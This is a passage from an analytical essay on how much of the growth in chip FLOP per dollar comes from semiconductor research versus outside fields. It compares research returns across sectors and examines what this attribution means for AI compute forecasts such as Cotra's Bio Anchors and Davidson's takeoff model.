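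The association's figures for the late 1970s contradict each other. In one passage it gives federal research as $1 billion and private research as $0.4 billion, but in another it gives each as about 0.02 percent of GDP in 1978. Rounding can't explain the difference, because two shares that both round to 0.02 differ by a factor of 1.7 at most, and $1 billion is 2.5 times $0.4 billion. By either set of figures, the federal share was far larger than it is now. The association also cites an estimate that the government paid for almost half of all semiconductor research from 1950 to 1970.

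This decline affects the estimate of r. Private research rose from 0.02 to 0.19 percent of GDP between 1978 and 2018, or 9.5-fold, while private and federal research together rose from 0.04 to 0.22 percent, or 5.5-fold. Counting federal research thus lowers the continuous growth rate of research relative to GDP from 5.6 to 4.3 percent a year. This gives a higher r, but one that applies only when federal and private research rise together.

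Government budgets don't show which research chip engineers used. Tracing the references in chip patents back to earlier papers and patents would be more direct, although engineers also use plenty of knowledge they never cite. The association also assumes that research takes five years to have its full economic effect, which may be reasonable for a new circuit design but would have been far too short for soft X-ray physics.

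### Two ways to correct r

The history of EUV supports Davidson's view that forecasts over longer periods should count a wider range of research. Research on X-ray telescopes helped improve the chips of 2019, though it had no effect on those of the 1980s.

The next two calculations are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose first that a share s of the growth in FLOP per dollar came from outside and would have come regardless of what the chip industry spent. Only the rest is a return on chip research:

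r = (1 − s) × 28% / 5.4%

If none of the growth came from outside the semiconductor industry, the result is Davidson's 5.2. It falls to 3.6 if 30 percent of the growth came from outside, and to 2.6 if half did. Total growth still includes the outside share.

Alternatively, suppose that all the growth came from one wide pool of research, in which a dollar spent on chips is worth as much as a dollar spent on any other part of computing and electronics. If the pool's cumulative total grew by 4 percent a year, r for the pool would be 28/4 = 7. By Davidson's totals, semiconductor research makes up about one fifth of the pool ($80 billion a year out of $400 billion), so doubling it alone enlarges the pool by only 20 percent:

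doublings of FLOP per dollar = 7 × log₂(1.2) ≈ 1.8

This estimate is probably too low, because research on lithography surely does more for chips than research on printers does. If each dollar of chip research counted for four times as much as a dollar of other research in the pool, chips would make up half of the weighted total. That total would grow by about 4.5 percent a year, since chip research grows faster than the rest, and the r for the pool would be 6.2. Doubling chip research would then raise the weighted total by half, which would produce 6.2 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 3.6 doublings.

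| Assumption | Doublings of FLOP per dollar from doubling cumulative chip research | Gain in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research caused all the growth | 5.2 | 36× |
| 30% came from outside | 3.6 | 12× |
| 50% came from outside | 2.6 | 6× |
| Wide pool, all dollars equal | 1.8 | 3.6× |
| Wide pool, chip dollars count fourfold | 3.6 | 12× |

None of these sources includes a measurement of s for chips, but Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains allows a rough check. Optics, chemistry and physics help chips mainly through the manufacturing process. Leaving aside number formats, sparsity and larger dies, Dally attributes a factor of 3 to the process and 12.5 to better instructions. These factors equal 1.6 and 3.6 doublings, so the process accounts for about 30 percent of their combined doublings. Outsiders deserve only part of the credit for manufacturing, so by this estimate s is less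 than about 30 percent.

The contribution from outside the industry could be larger for other reasons. Universities also did research on the specialised circuits behind Dally's factor of 12.5. AI researchers helped make coarser number formats usable by finding ways to keep neural networks accurate with fewer bits. That work doesn't affect Davidson's 28 percent, which describes 32-bit arithmetic, but it would affect any r calculated for the speed of 4-bit or 8-bit chips.

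The first correction can also be too large, because it treats outside research as independent of the chip industry. Intel's consortium hired more than 100 researchers at the national laboratories when the researchers' government funding ended. If larger chip budgets regularly draw in outside experts this way, some of the "outside" share rises with industry spending and should be included in r.

### Inputs that depend on one another

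Both corrections add contributions together, but many contributions are complements, so each is worth more when the others are available. In the mid-2000s, EUV still lacked a powerful enough light source, defect-free masks and a sufficiently sensitive photoresist. Solving only one of these problems would have left the machine unfit for production.

A simple formula shows what this does to shares of credit. Let x be progress inside the chip industry and y progress in the fields it relies on, both starting at 1, and let hardware performance be:

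A = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

If x and y both grow 16-fold, A also grows 16-fold, which is four doublings. If the chip industry had made no progress while the other fields advanced, A would have grown only 1.9-fold, or 0.9 doublings. By this test, the industry was responsible for 3.1 of the four doublings, or 77 percent. The same test gives the other fields 77 percent too, so the two shares add up to 154 percent. Both shares are correct, but a forecaster who subtracts one from 100 percent to get the other will calculate 23 percent instead of 77.

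In this formula, A doubles if x and y both double, but rises by only a third if x alone doubles, and progress in x alone can never more than double A. An r calculated from decades in which chips and their neighbouring fields advanced together would therefore overestimate the effect of a surge in chip research alone.

The effect of a missing input depends on whether engineers can find a way around it. Chipmakers could keep using older lithography machines by accepting 34 steps instead of nine, but they had no comparable alternative when 450-millimetre wafers did not become available. Complementarity probably limits hardware progress more over a few years than over several decades, because over the longer period companies have time to pay for the missing input, as Intel did.

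### Feedback between research fields

Fields can also speed one another up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the semi-endogenous model to a network of research sectors, where progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. The paper derives the condition under which growth becomes "explosive", meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

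A made-up example shows how such a loop works. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in chips leads to a 5 percent improvement in design software, which in turn improves chips by another 2 percent. That 2 percent then improves software by another 1 percent, and so on. Each round is a fifth the size of the one before, so the chip improvements add up to 12.5 percent. If each round were at least as large as the one before, the improvements would continue indefinitely.

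In the full model, diminishing returns counteract the loop. Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A sector with poor returns of its own can therefore still contribute to explosive growth if it helps other sectors enough.

The historical r for chips already includes whatever feedback there was from better computers to chip design. Adding a bonus to r = 5.2 for improvements in the computers used to design chips therefore counts the same gains twice. An addition is justified only if the feedback becomes stronger than it was in the past, for example because AI systems take over research tasks.

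Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, simulated growth became infinite within six years. Economists call this a singularity, and no real economy could reach it. Davidson and colleagues assumed how strongly the sectors affect one another instead of measuring how much chips have benefited from neighbouring sectors, so the simulation can't be used to estimate s. They also considered bottlenecks, the same problem that delayed EUV, and found that these don't overturn the result if the automation of research tasks advances fast enough.

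## Whether other sectors could have grown as fast

If rising research budgets alone explained the pace of chip progress, other industries could have kept up by raising theirs. For that to be true, other technologies would have had to improve as fast as chips for the same growth in research, and research on them would have had to be able to grow that fast. The available figures are strong evidence against the first condition. Almost any single field could have met the second, though not all of them at once.

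### Returns to research in other fields

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues compare transistor counts with crop yields, medicine, company sales and the whole US economy. They use the semi-endogenous model with λ set to 1 and write β for 1−φ:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × annual research

The constant α sets the pace of progress, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Research productivity is α × A^(−β), so it falls β times as fast as A grows. This means β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of A. For chips, that is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. The returns to research, r, are 1/β.

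The last two columns of the table, which are not in the working paper, show r and how fast each field would have improved if its research had grown as fast as chip research.

| Output | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r | Growth if research grew 6.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 35% |
| Company sales, three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 6% |
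| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.7% |
| US total factor productivity, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 | 2.0% |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 | 1.0–1.8% |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 | 1.1–1.8% |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 | 0.9–1.5% |

The ranges come from two versions of the calculation for each crop. The second version is omitted for cotton because it gives a β of −0.9. Research productivity rose in that version, and the formula for r makes no sense when β is negative.

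By these figures, research growth that raised transistor counts by 35 percent a year would have raised crop yields by 1 to 3 percent a year. The historical record supports this estimate. *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that yields of the four crops grew about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by 4 to 6 percent a year. If yields grew steadily, crop research must also have grown by 4 to 6 percent a year. Transistor counts grew more than twenty times as fast as crop yields, even though chip research grew not much faster than crop research.

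Returns to research look higher for companies than for crops, but the company figures are harder to interpret. A company can raise its sales by taking customers from a competitor, without improving any technology. The estimate also depends on the method. A β of 1.1 gives an r of 0.9 and implies that sales grew about 10 percent a year. Research at the same companies grew 6.7 percent a year, so dividing sales growth by research growth gives an r of 1.5. The two methods agree only when output grows at a steady rate, and growth at these companies was slowing.

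Comparisons of r across fields also depend on the units used to measure progress. If engineers had measured chips by the width of a transistor instead of the number that fit on a chip, measured progress would have been 17.5 percent a year and r would have been 2.5, because width falls only half as fast as the count rises. The choice of unit matters when comparing chips with corn, but not to a compute forecaster, who only needs to know about FLOP per dollar. Still, it could hardly explain the whole gap, because bringing r for chips down to the level of the US economy would require a unit in which doubling the transistor count registers as a 4 percent improvement.

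Crop research became less productive even when yield gains are measured in absolute amounts instead of percentages. A book from the OECD gives an example in which constant research adds a constant amount to crop yields each year, so growth slows from 1.5 to 1.0 percent. Some economists would deny that ideas have become harder to find in this case, which corresponds to a β of exactly 1. Every crop estimate in the table is well above 1, which means that each researcher added a smaller and smaller amount to yields.

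### Falling research productivity with high returns

Bloom and colleagues find it puzzling that research productivity fell so quickly in the fastest-growing part of the economy. The rate of decline is β times the growth rate, which gives 7 percent a year for chips (0.2 × 35 percent) and about 5 percent for the US economy (3.4 × 1.5 percent). Each percent of growth reduced research productivity much less in chips than in the wider economy, but chips improved so much faster that their research productivity still fell more quickly.

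Each doubling of the transistor count took about 1.15 (2^0.2) times as much research as the one before. For the US economy, the factor is about 11 (2^3.4). For corn, it would be at least 23, but that figure extends the trend beyond the data, because corn yields rose only about 1.7-fold in the forty years covered.

Bloom and colleagues also write that research grew faster in semiconductors than in any other part of the economy, but their company data make this doubtful. At the 149 companies whose sales they could follow over four decades, research grew 8.7 percent a year, faster than the 6.8 percent for chips. But companies had to survive and keep growing to be in that sample, so the average company probably expanded its research more slowly.

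### Why chips may be easier to improve

One explanation is physical. A smaller transistor takes up less silicon, and until the early 2000s it also switched faster and used less energy per switch. Printing finer lines therefore improved cost, speed and power together. In most technologies, engineers who improve one of these often have to give up some of another. For example, an aircraft that flies faster usually burns more fuel.

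The explanation fits chips best before about 2004, when clock rates stalled. It can't account for the later gains from matrix units and lower-precision number formats, which came from using transistors differently.

A second explanation concerns how the parts of a design depend on one another. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part affects the cost of d parts, including itself. In each attempt at innovation, an inventor picks a part at random and draws new random costs for all the parts it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows a simple rule:

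cost = constant × (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If γ and d are both 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If γ stays at 1 but each part affects three parts (d is 3), doubling the attempts cuts the cost by only 21 percent, because a change that helps one part often harms the others. That is close to the 20 percent that manufacturers typically save when cumulative production doubles. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate of improvement, so the billions of transistors on a chip do not by themselves make it slow to improve.

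If the number of attempts rises in proportion to cumulative research, the formula gives r = 1/(γd). Every part affects at least itself, so d is at least 1 and simplifying a design cannot raise r above 1/γ. An r of 5 therefore requires a γ of 0.2 or less. When γ is 0.2, halving a part's cost lowers the chance of finding a further improvement by 13 percent, compared with 50 percent when γ is 1. Having few interacting parts could explain some of the advantage of chips, but the parts themselves must also have been unusually easy to improve.

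Chipmaking probably has many interacting parts, since the lithography, materials and tools for a node all have to work together. McNerney and colleagues illustrate dependencies between parts with the design of a car's brake system, and they give no value of d for a chip factory.

In their model, a part that is much harder to change than the rest becomes a bottleneck. It eventually accounts for most of the cost, and progress comes in large jumps after long pauses. Progress is smoother if several parts are equally hard to change. The smooth growth of transistor counts suggests that no single part delayed chip improvements for long. When one part was late, engineers often found a way around it, as they did while EUV was delayed.

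*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) makes the broader criticism that no model of this kind includes the exchange between science and technology. This gap seems serious for chips, because inventors could have tried random changes to a deep-ultraviolet machine for decades without arriving at EUV, which started as research on X-ray optics.

Expectations may have helped too. In the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Flamm suggests that Moore's law may have "happened because everyone believed it was going to happen". Other industries could also have agreed on a schedule, but it would have helped only if their engineers could meet it.

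### Improvement rates across 1,757 technologies

A handful of crops is a small sample for judging whether chips are exceptional. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts more than five million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into groups that share a function and a body of knowledge, and estimates a rate of improvement for each of 1,757 groups.

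| Technology | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Liquid-crystal displays | 129% |
| Optical data storage | 46% |
| Fibre-optic transmission | 45% |
| Semiconductor devices | 43% |
| Solid-state memory | 41% |
| Magnetic data storage | 20% |
| Combustion engines | 14% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13% |
| Electric motors | 9% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% |

The fast-improving technologies in this list mostly handle information, while the slow ones handle matter or energy, which supports the physical explanation. Engineers can store a bit in ever less material, but an engine still has to move a car of roughly the same weight. Magnetic storage is an exception, since it also packs bits into less space but improved less than half as fast as optical storage.

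Chips improve quickly in this comparison, but so do many other technologies. The average technology improved by 19 percent a year, and more than 60 percent of the groups improved by less than 12.5 percent. Singh and colleagues take 36.5 percent as the rate for Moore's law, and 201 groups improved faster than that, including 106 in computers and communications. Software and networks run on chips, so part of their improvement probably comes from better hardware. Outside computers and communications, only about 6 percent of groups improved faster than the rate for Moore's law.

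The rates are estimated from patents rather than measured. For 30 technologies with measured rates, Singh and colleagues related the rate to how central the patents are, meaning how often they lie on the chains of citations that link earlier inventions to later ones. They then used that relation to estimate rates for all the other groups. Centrality runs from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.1 changes the estimated rate by a factor of 1.9, so the figure for any one technology is rough. Network management software tops the full list at 229 percent a year, which would mean that its performance at least triples every year. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have rarely, if ever, measured long-run progress in software, so it is hard to check whether such rates are realistic.

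Singh and colleagues also tested whether technologies with more patents improve faster, using the number of patents as a rough measure of research effort. Patent counts explained only about 2 percent of the variation in improvement rates. This is evidence against the simple view that chips improved fastest because they received the most research. It is much weaker evidence about r, because in the semi-endogenous model the rate of progress depends on how fast cumulative research grows, not on how large it is. A large, old field with flat budgets should therefore improve slowly. A better test would compare improvement rates with the growth of patenting in each field.

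The paper does cite earlier work by Magee and others that comes closer to such a test. That work found that performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. If patents track research well, this finding is a problem for any forecast that ties progress to research growth. But a semiconductor patent from 1980 and one from 2010 may represent very different amounts of work, so research could have grown much faster than the patent count.

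### Which fields researchers study

The fields for which anyone has calculated r are not a random sample. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, Bloom and colleagues explain that they chose cases mainly by whether they could get data on both progress and research. They wanted to include the price of light, which has a long data series. But light became cheaper through better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to assemble a research series covering all of these.

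This rule leaves out the technologies that most obviously depend on several industries. It keeps fields where it seems reasonable to match an industry's progress with its own research, including chips, even though other fields contributed to them. The sample may therefore make an industry's own research look more important than it is for technology in general.

Speed probably affects the choice as well. Moore's law attracted attention because chips improved so quickly, and a field picked for its past success has probably had some luck. This effect can be strong over short periods. Research productivity rose at 22 percent of the 1,712 companies that Bloom and colleagues could follow for two decades, and someone who studied only that 22 percent would conclude that ideas were getting easier to find. Luck is a weaker explanation for chips because their transistor counts kept doubling for more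 than forty years.

Selection bias is a much bigger problem for someone applying r = 5 from semiconductors to other sectors, such as batteries or drug discovery, than for someone forecasting future chips. Chip forecasters have good reason to look at past chips, however unusual they are.

Measurement could also exaggerate the contrast if progress in other fields is hard to count. This is plausible for medicine. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life saved per 100,000 people, and they give no β for it because the result would depend on the units. Their estimate of the annual fall in research productivity for cancer also varies, from 0.6 percent if they count all publications as research to 5.7 percent if they count only clinical trials.

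Research productivity for cancer also changed direction. It rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, but then the gain per published clinical trial fell from more than eight years of life to just over one by 2006. Bloom and colleagues infer that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder. A single β can't describe such a history, and an r calculated from the early years would have been far too optimistic.

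The low returns for crops are probably real. A bushel of corn is much the same product as it was in 1969, while a transistor count misses changes in speed, power and design. Weather and fertiliser also affect yields, but only an enormous error could hide progress at anything like 35 percent a year.

### Could research elsewhere have grown faster?

Chip research grew by 6.8 percent a year, which was not extraordinary. Across Bloom and colleagues' company samples, research grew by 2.4 to 8.8 percent a year. Research in parts of an industry can grow much faster for a while, as it did at Nvidia and ASML. Governments can also expand a field without waiting for customer demand, as the United States did with space research after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

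Faster research growth would have helped other fields, but not enough to catch up with chips. If research on corn had grown 19 percent a year, as Nvidia's did from 2016 to 2021, yields would have grown 2.6 to 4.2 percent a year, based on the table's values of β. To match the 35 percent growth of transistor counts, corn research would have had to grow at a continuously compounded rate of at least 157 percent a year, which is nearly a fivefold increase every year.

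Small fields can also grow in ways that the economy as a whole can't. Even after forty years of fast growth, private chip research in the United States was only 0.19 percent of GDP, so another field could have followed the same path without much strain. If a hundred fields had done so, together they would now spend 19 percent of GDP on research. Similarly, if researchers made up 1 percent of all workers and their number grew 19 percent a year, every worker would be a researcher within about 25 years.

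Other sectors may not have had enough demand to pay for faster growth. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research expanded because information technology is useful almost everywhere. Demand for better chips grew so fast that companies kept paying for research even as each researcher achieved less. Farmers and seed companies had less reason to do the same because there is a limit to how much corn people will eat.

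High returns probably also attracted research. A company that gets five doublings from each doubling of its research has a much stronger reason to expand that research than one that gets a fifth of a doubling. A field with a low r could have received more money, but mostly from a government or another sponsor willing to accept poor returns.

War provides the clearest cases of such spending. Singh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lafond and others on military production in the Second World War, when governments ordered huge quantities regardless of how easily costs would fall. Growing production experience and a general trend over time each contributed about half of the fall in costs. So a surge in effort does speed up progress outside the chip industry, but because this surge was in production rather than research, the study can't provide a value of r.

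### Competition for researchers

Other fields might also have improved more slowly because the chip industry hired people they needed. In that case, some of the gap between chips and other sectors would exist because chip progress held the others back. A future surge in chip research could then also slow the neighbouring fields that chips depend on.

The growth rates of research limit how large this effect could have been. Chip research grew 6.8 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, while research across the US economy grew about 5.2 percent, so the chip industry's share of all research roughly doubled. If its share had stayed constant, the industry would have had about half as many researchers in 2014. So at most about half of its researchers were people other fields would otherwise have employed, and fewer if the industry's growth persuaded more students to become engineers. The true figure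 is uncertain because the chip series includes companies in Asia and Europe.

The effect could still have been severe in a few specialities, such as optics or plasma physics, where experts are few. Software companies could also have drawn talented people away from chips, as Guzey and colleagues suppose.

Erdil and colleagues raise a related problem for any estimate of r. When a field already spends a great deal, doubling the budget may not double the research, because part of the money goes into higher pay. Dividing spending by wages corrects for some of this. But they cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the correction may not be enough, because the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. If so, effective research on chips grew more slowly than 6.8 percent a year, and r per unit of effective research is above 5. That higher figure would not apply to forecasts that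 measure research in dollars, since each extra dollar would buy less research.

Career and salary records would provide better evidence. Patents name their inventors, so an economist could identify people who moved into semiconductors and check whether progress slowed in the fields they left. If chip companies were competing for a fixed supply of specialists, salaries for physicists and electrical engineers should have risen faster than those of other graduates whenever chip budgets jumped. If salaries barely moved and enrolment in those subjects rose a few years later, new graduates filled most of the jobs.

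## What the attribution does to compute forecasts

Unlike a forecast that extends the past price trend, one based on research budgets depends on r, and an error in r matters more the faster those budgets grow. The two methods therefore give similar answers while chip research grows at its usual pace, and very different ones if it grows much faster.

### Extending the price trend

Ajeya Cotra used the first method in Bio Anchors in 2020. She expected FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years and to level off by 2100 after a millionfold gain, according to the post series *Transformative AI and Compute*. A gain that size is about 20 doublings, which would take 50 years at a constant pace. It takes longer in Cotra's model because growth slows near the ceiling.

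Cotra could identify sources for a 144-fold gain over about twenty years, somewhat short of the 256-fold gain implied by her own trend of a doubling every 2.5 years. Some of the gain she identified would come from better chips and some from cheaper ones. If improvement slows, chipmakers can keep each design in production for longer, which spreads its research cost over more chips. She considered the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of her model.

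Cotra's forecast has held up well so far. For 2025, she expected 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, with chips running at about a third of their peak speed. At about a third of its peak speed, the hypothetical $30,000 chip from the first section, which resembles an H100, would deliver about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Her growth rate matches the measured rate for 32-bit arithmetic but is lower than the rates for 16-bit arithmetic (doubling every 2.0 years) and for Epoch AI's purchase data (every 1.7 years). Over five years, even the largest of these gaps amounts to less than a factor of two.

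Cotra made a much larger error in forecasting algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that she and Davidson were both close on hardware prices and spending, but expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, that error compounds to a factor of 65. According to the post, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043 when the growth rates are corrected.

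*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be the recalculation behind that claim, attributes only part of the change to the new growth rates. On their own, they moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from assuming that AI systems in 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.

Other forecasters predicted hardware progress less accurately. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with those of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecasts implied that FLOP per dollar would double every 4.1 years, and even their most aggressive forecasts implied a doubling every 2.6 years. Both rates are slower than any measured for AI chips since.

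Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post, objected that Cotra gave the price trend a single value instead of a range. This made her model overconfident, though hardware was far from her largest uncertainty. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, her estimates of the compute needed for advanced AI spanned more than 20 factors of ten.

### Forecasting from research budgets

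In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that spending on chip research will grow 17 percent a year after inflation once governments and large companies "wake up" to the economic value of advanced AI. This is in line with past research booms. Once cumulative research grows at the same rate:

growth of FLOP per dollar = 5.2 × 17% = 88%

At this continuous rate, FLOP per dollar would grow 2.4-fold each year and double about every nine months. Over a decade, it would grow almost 7,000-fold, compared with 16-fold at 28 percent.

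Before the boom, however, Davidson's model predicts slower progress than Cotra's. When he wrote, cumulative research was growing about 6 percent a year but annual research only 4 to 5 percent, and the growth rate of cumulative research moves towards that of annual research over time. With an r of 5.2, the growth of FLOP per dollar would fall to between 21 and 26 percent a year, so FLOP per dollar would double every 2.7 to 3.3 years.

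That slowdown does not appear in Epoch AI's data on chip purchases, where performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023 (40 percent as a continuous rate). Three years of prices can't refute the model, particularly when buyers were switching to a new generation of chips. Research at AI chip designers may also have grown faster than research in the industry as a whole.

Contributions from other fields would soften such a slowdown. If half of past growth came from those fields and continued regardless, 4 percent growth in cumulative chip research would give overall growth of 24 percent instead of 21. Crediting all past growth to the chip industry therefore makes a forecast too low when the industry's research slows and too high when it speeds up.

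### Why the faster pace takes more than ten years to arrive

The 88 percent applies to cumulative research, which responds slowly to a change in annual spending. Davidson expects a delay of more than ten years before FLOP per dollar grows at the new rate.

A short calculation shows why. Let annual research start at 1 and cumulative research at 18.5, so that the total grows 5.4 percent a year. Annual research then begins to grow at 17 percent. After t years:

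annual research = e^(0.17t)

cumulative research = 18.5 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) / 0.17

Dividing the first by the second gives the growth rate of cumulative research, and multiplying that by 5.2 gives the growth rate of FLOP per dollar.

| Years after the change | Annual research | Cumulative research | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 18.5 | 5.4% | 28% |
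| 5 | 2.3 | 26.4 | 8.9% | 46% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 44.8 | 12.2% | 63% |
| 15 | 12.8 | 88.0 | 14.6% | 76% |
| 20 | 30.0 | 188.9 | 15.9% | 82% |

After ten years the industry spends 5.5 times as much each year, but the growth rate of FLOP per dollar has moved only a little over half of the way from 28 to 88 percent. FLOP per dollar has risen about 100-fold over the decade, and a forecast that applied the 88 percent rate from the first day would overestimate that gain by a factor of almost 70.

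FLOP per dollar might never grow at the full rate. Davidson assumes that research spending stops growing rapidly once it reaches 3 percent of world output, or about $2.5 trillion a year, which is more than the world now spends on all research. Starting from $70 billion, the industry would reach that level after about twenty years of 17 percent growth. In the table, FLOP per dollar is then growing 82 percent a year, and that growth would slow afterward.

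A sudden increase in spending would shorten the delay. If annual research doubled overnight and then grew 17 percent a year, FLOP per dollar would immediately start growing 56 percent a year, and would rise about 1,100-fold over ten years instead of 100-fold. Davidson worries that his model is too conservative because it leaves out such a jump. But duplicated work would make a jump less effective, and Davidson notes that it also lengthens the delay.

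### Forecasts under corrected returns

The 88 percent also assumes that chip research caused all past growth. If a share s came from outside and continues at its old pace, only the rest speeds up:

growth of FLOP per dollar = s × 28% + (1 − s) × 5.2 × 17%

The table applies this to the outside shares used earlier, which are illustrations, not estimates. The ten-year gain includes the delay. The last column shows how much extra chip research is needed to double FLOP per dollar once, assuming the industry spends $80 billion a year and its cumulative research is worth 18.5 times that, or about $1.5 trillion.

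| Outside share | Eventual growth | Doubling time | Gain in the first ten years | Research cost of one extra doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 9 months | 100× | $210 billion |
| 30% | 70% | 12 months | 58× | $310 billion |
| 50% | 58% | 14 months | 40× | $450 billion |

In the first ten years, attribution changes the result by a factor of 2.5 at most, because cumulative research has not yet sped up much. The delay affects the result far more. In a later decade at the full rates, the difference between 88 and 58 percent a year would compound to a factor of 20. Attribution matters sooner if spending jumps. If it doubles overnight, as described above, the ten-year gain falls from 1,100-fold to about 130-fold when half of past growth came from outside semiconductor research.

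The costs in the last column help show whether a research boom would make financial sense. Davidson points out that a company about to spend $1 trillion on computing for one training run could justify spending $500 billion on research to double FLOP per dollar, since it would then need only half as much hardware. All three costs are below $500 billion. So even if half of past progress came from other fields, a large research programme could still pay for itself, although by a smaller margin. Duplicated work would raise the costs, and the company would have to start the research years before the training run.

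These forecasts, like the corrected values of r, are too low if chip budgets attract outside researchers, and too high if chip research advances faster than the fields it relies on. The hardware improvement that comes from those fields would also speed up if AI systems did some of their research.

### Physical limits and factory costs

Both methods extrapolate, and neither can predict when improvements will run out. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within today's general approach to building chips. The total improvement could be about a millionfold if chips approach Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computation. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so escapes this limit, could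 conceivably go further.

At Cotra's pace, a 100-fold gain takes 17 years. It takes ten in the research boom calculated above, so the industry would exhaust the current paradigm while FLOP per dollar was growing 63 percent a year. Growth of 88 percent would require a new kind of hardware, and the historical value of r doesn't show that one will be ready in time. Prices could fall somewhat further than efficiency improves, since manufacturers could keep making the same chips more cheaply.

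Cotra's estimate of a 144-fold gain without new technologies is close to the Forethought estimate, so most of her millionfold hardware gain also depends on new technologies. If hardware progress ends at 144-fold, her model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 falls from 78 to 34 percent.

Davidson's model lowers r as hardware approaches its limits, but he says in the *Takeoff speeds report* that he did not study current chip technology in detail. He adds that progress under a new paradigm could be faster than before. That is possible, but moving to one would probably involve a long wait like the one for EUV.

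Rising factory costs could slow progress sooner. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, a continuous growth rate of 17 percent a year. TSMC's Fab 18, which opened in 2020, cost about $17 billion. If the rule held, a comparable factory would cost about $96 billion in 2030. That is almost three quarters of the whole industry's yearly capital spending when Davidson wrote, which he gives as $130 billion.

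A more expensive factory doesn't make chips more expensive if it produces proportionally more of them. That has mostly been the case, which is why companies kept building larger factories. But companies can't build a fraction of a factory, so if sales grow more slowly than factory costs, fewer companies will be able to afford the next node, and they will need longer to save for it. Semiconductor revenue grew 6 percent a year from 2012 to 2020, far slower than factory costs grow under Rock's law. The AI boom has made large factories easier to finance, so this constraint would mainly matter if the boom ended.

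*Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* makes a related argument against extending the price trend. Computing became cheaper while investment was growing exponentially, and investment can't outgrow the economy forever. If the growth in investment drove the price decline, the decline should slow noticeably by about 2040. The forecast therefore depends on how much of the decline came from investment in factories, as well as how much came from research.

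### Which way each error pushes a forecast

Some errors come from the choice of measure. A forecast of FLOP per dollar, for example, will be too optimistic for work limited by memory. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* reports that memory per dollar has risen about 18 percent a year since 2010, compared with the 32 percent that Cotra's doubling time implies for arithmetic. Over ten years, those rates give a fivefold gain in memory and a sixteenfold gain in arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 2026 report by Jason Li that compares hardware for running AI models by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

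The choice of research total can instead raise a forecast. Davidson's total covers the whole semiconductor industry, whose research grows more slowly than Nvidia's. If cumulative research grew 19 percent a year, the r of 2.0 calculated earlier for Nvidia's budget would imply that FLOP per dollar grows 38 percent a year, well above the 21 to 26 percent that his industry-wide model predicts without a boom.

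| Source of error | Effect on a forecast of FLOP per dollar | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting outside research to the chip industry | Too high in a research boom | Extra chip budgets speed up only part of the progress |
| Treating number-format gains as repeatable | Too high | Formats have shrunk to 4 bits and can't shrink much further |
| Ignoring physical limits | Too high | The current paradigm may have only about 100-fold left |
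| Ignoring rising factory costs | Too high | New nodes may arrive later or cost more per chip |
| Using a broad research total | Too low over a few years | Research on AI chips grows faster than the industry's |
| Leaving out a jump in spending | Too low | Cumulative research speeds up sooner |
| Assuming no new paradigm | Too low over decades | A new technology could raise or remove the ceiling |
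| Ignoring margins and shortages | Either | Prices can move without any change in the chips |

These errors partly cancel, but a forecaster can't count on that, because they affect different periods. A surge in AI chip design could raise growth within two or three years, while physical limits would probably take more than a decade to slow it.

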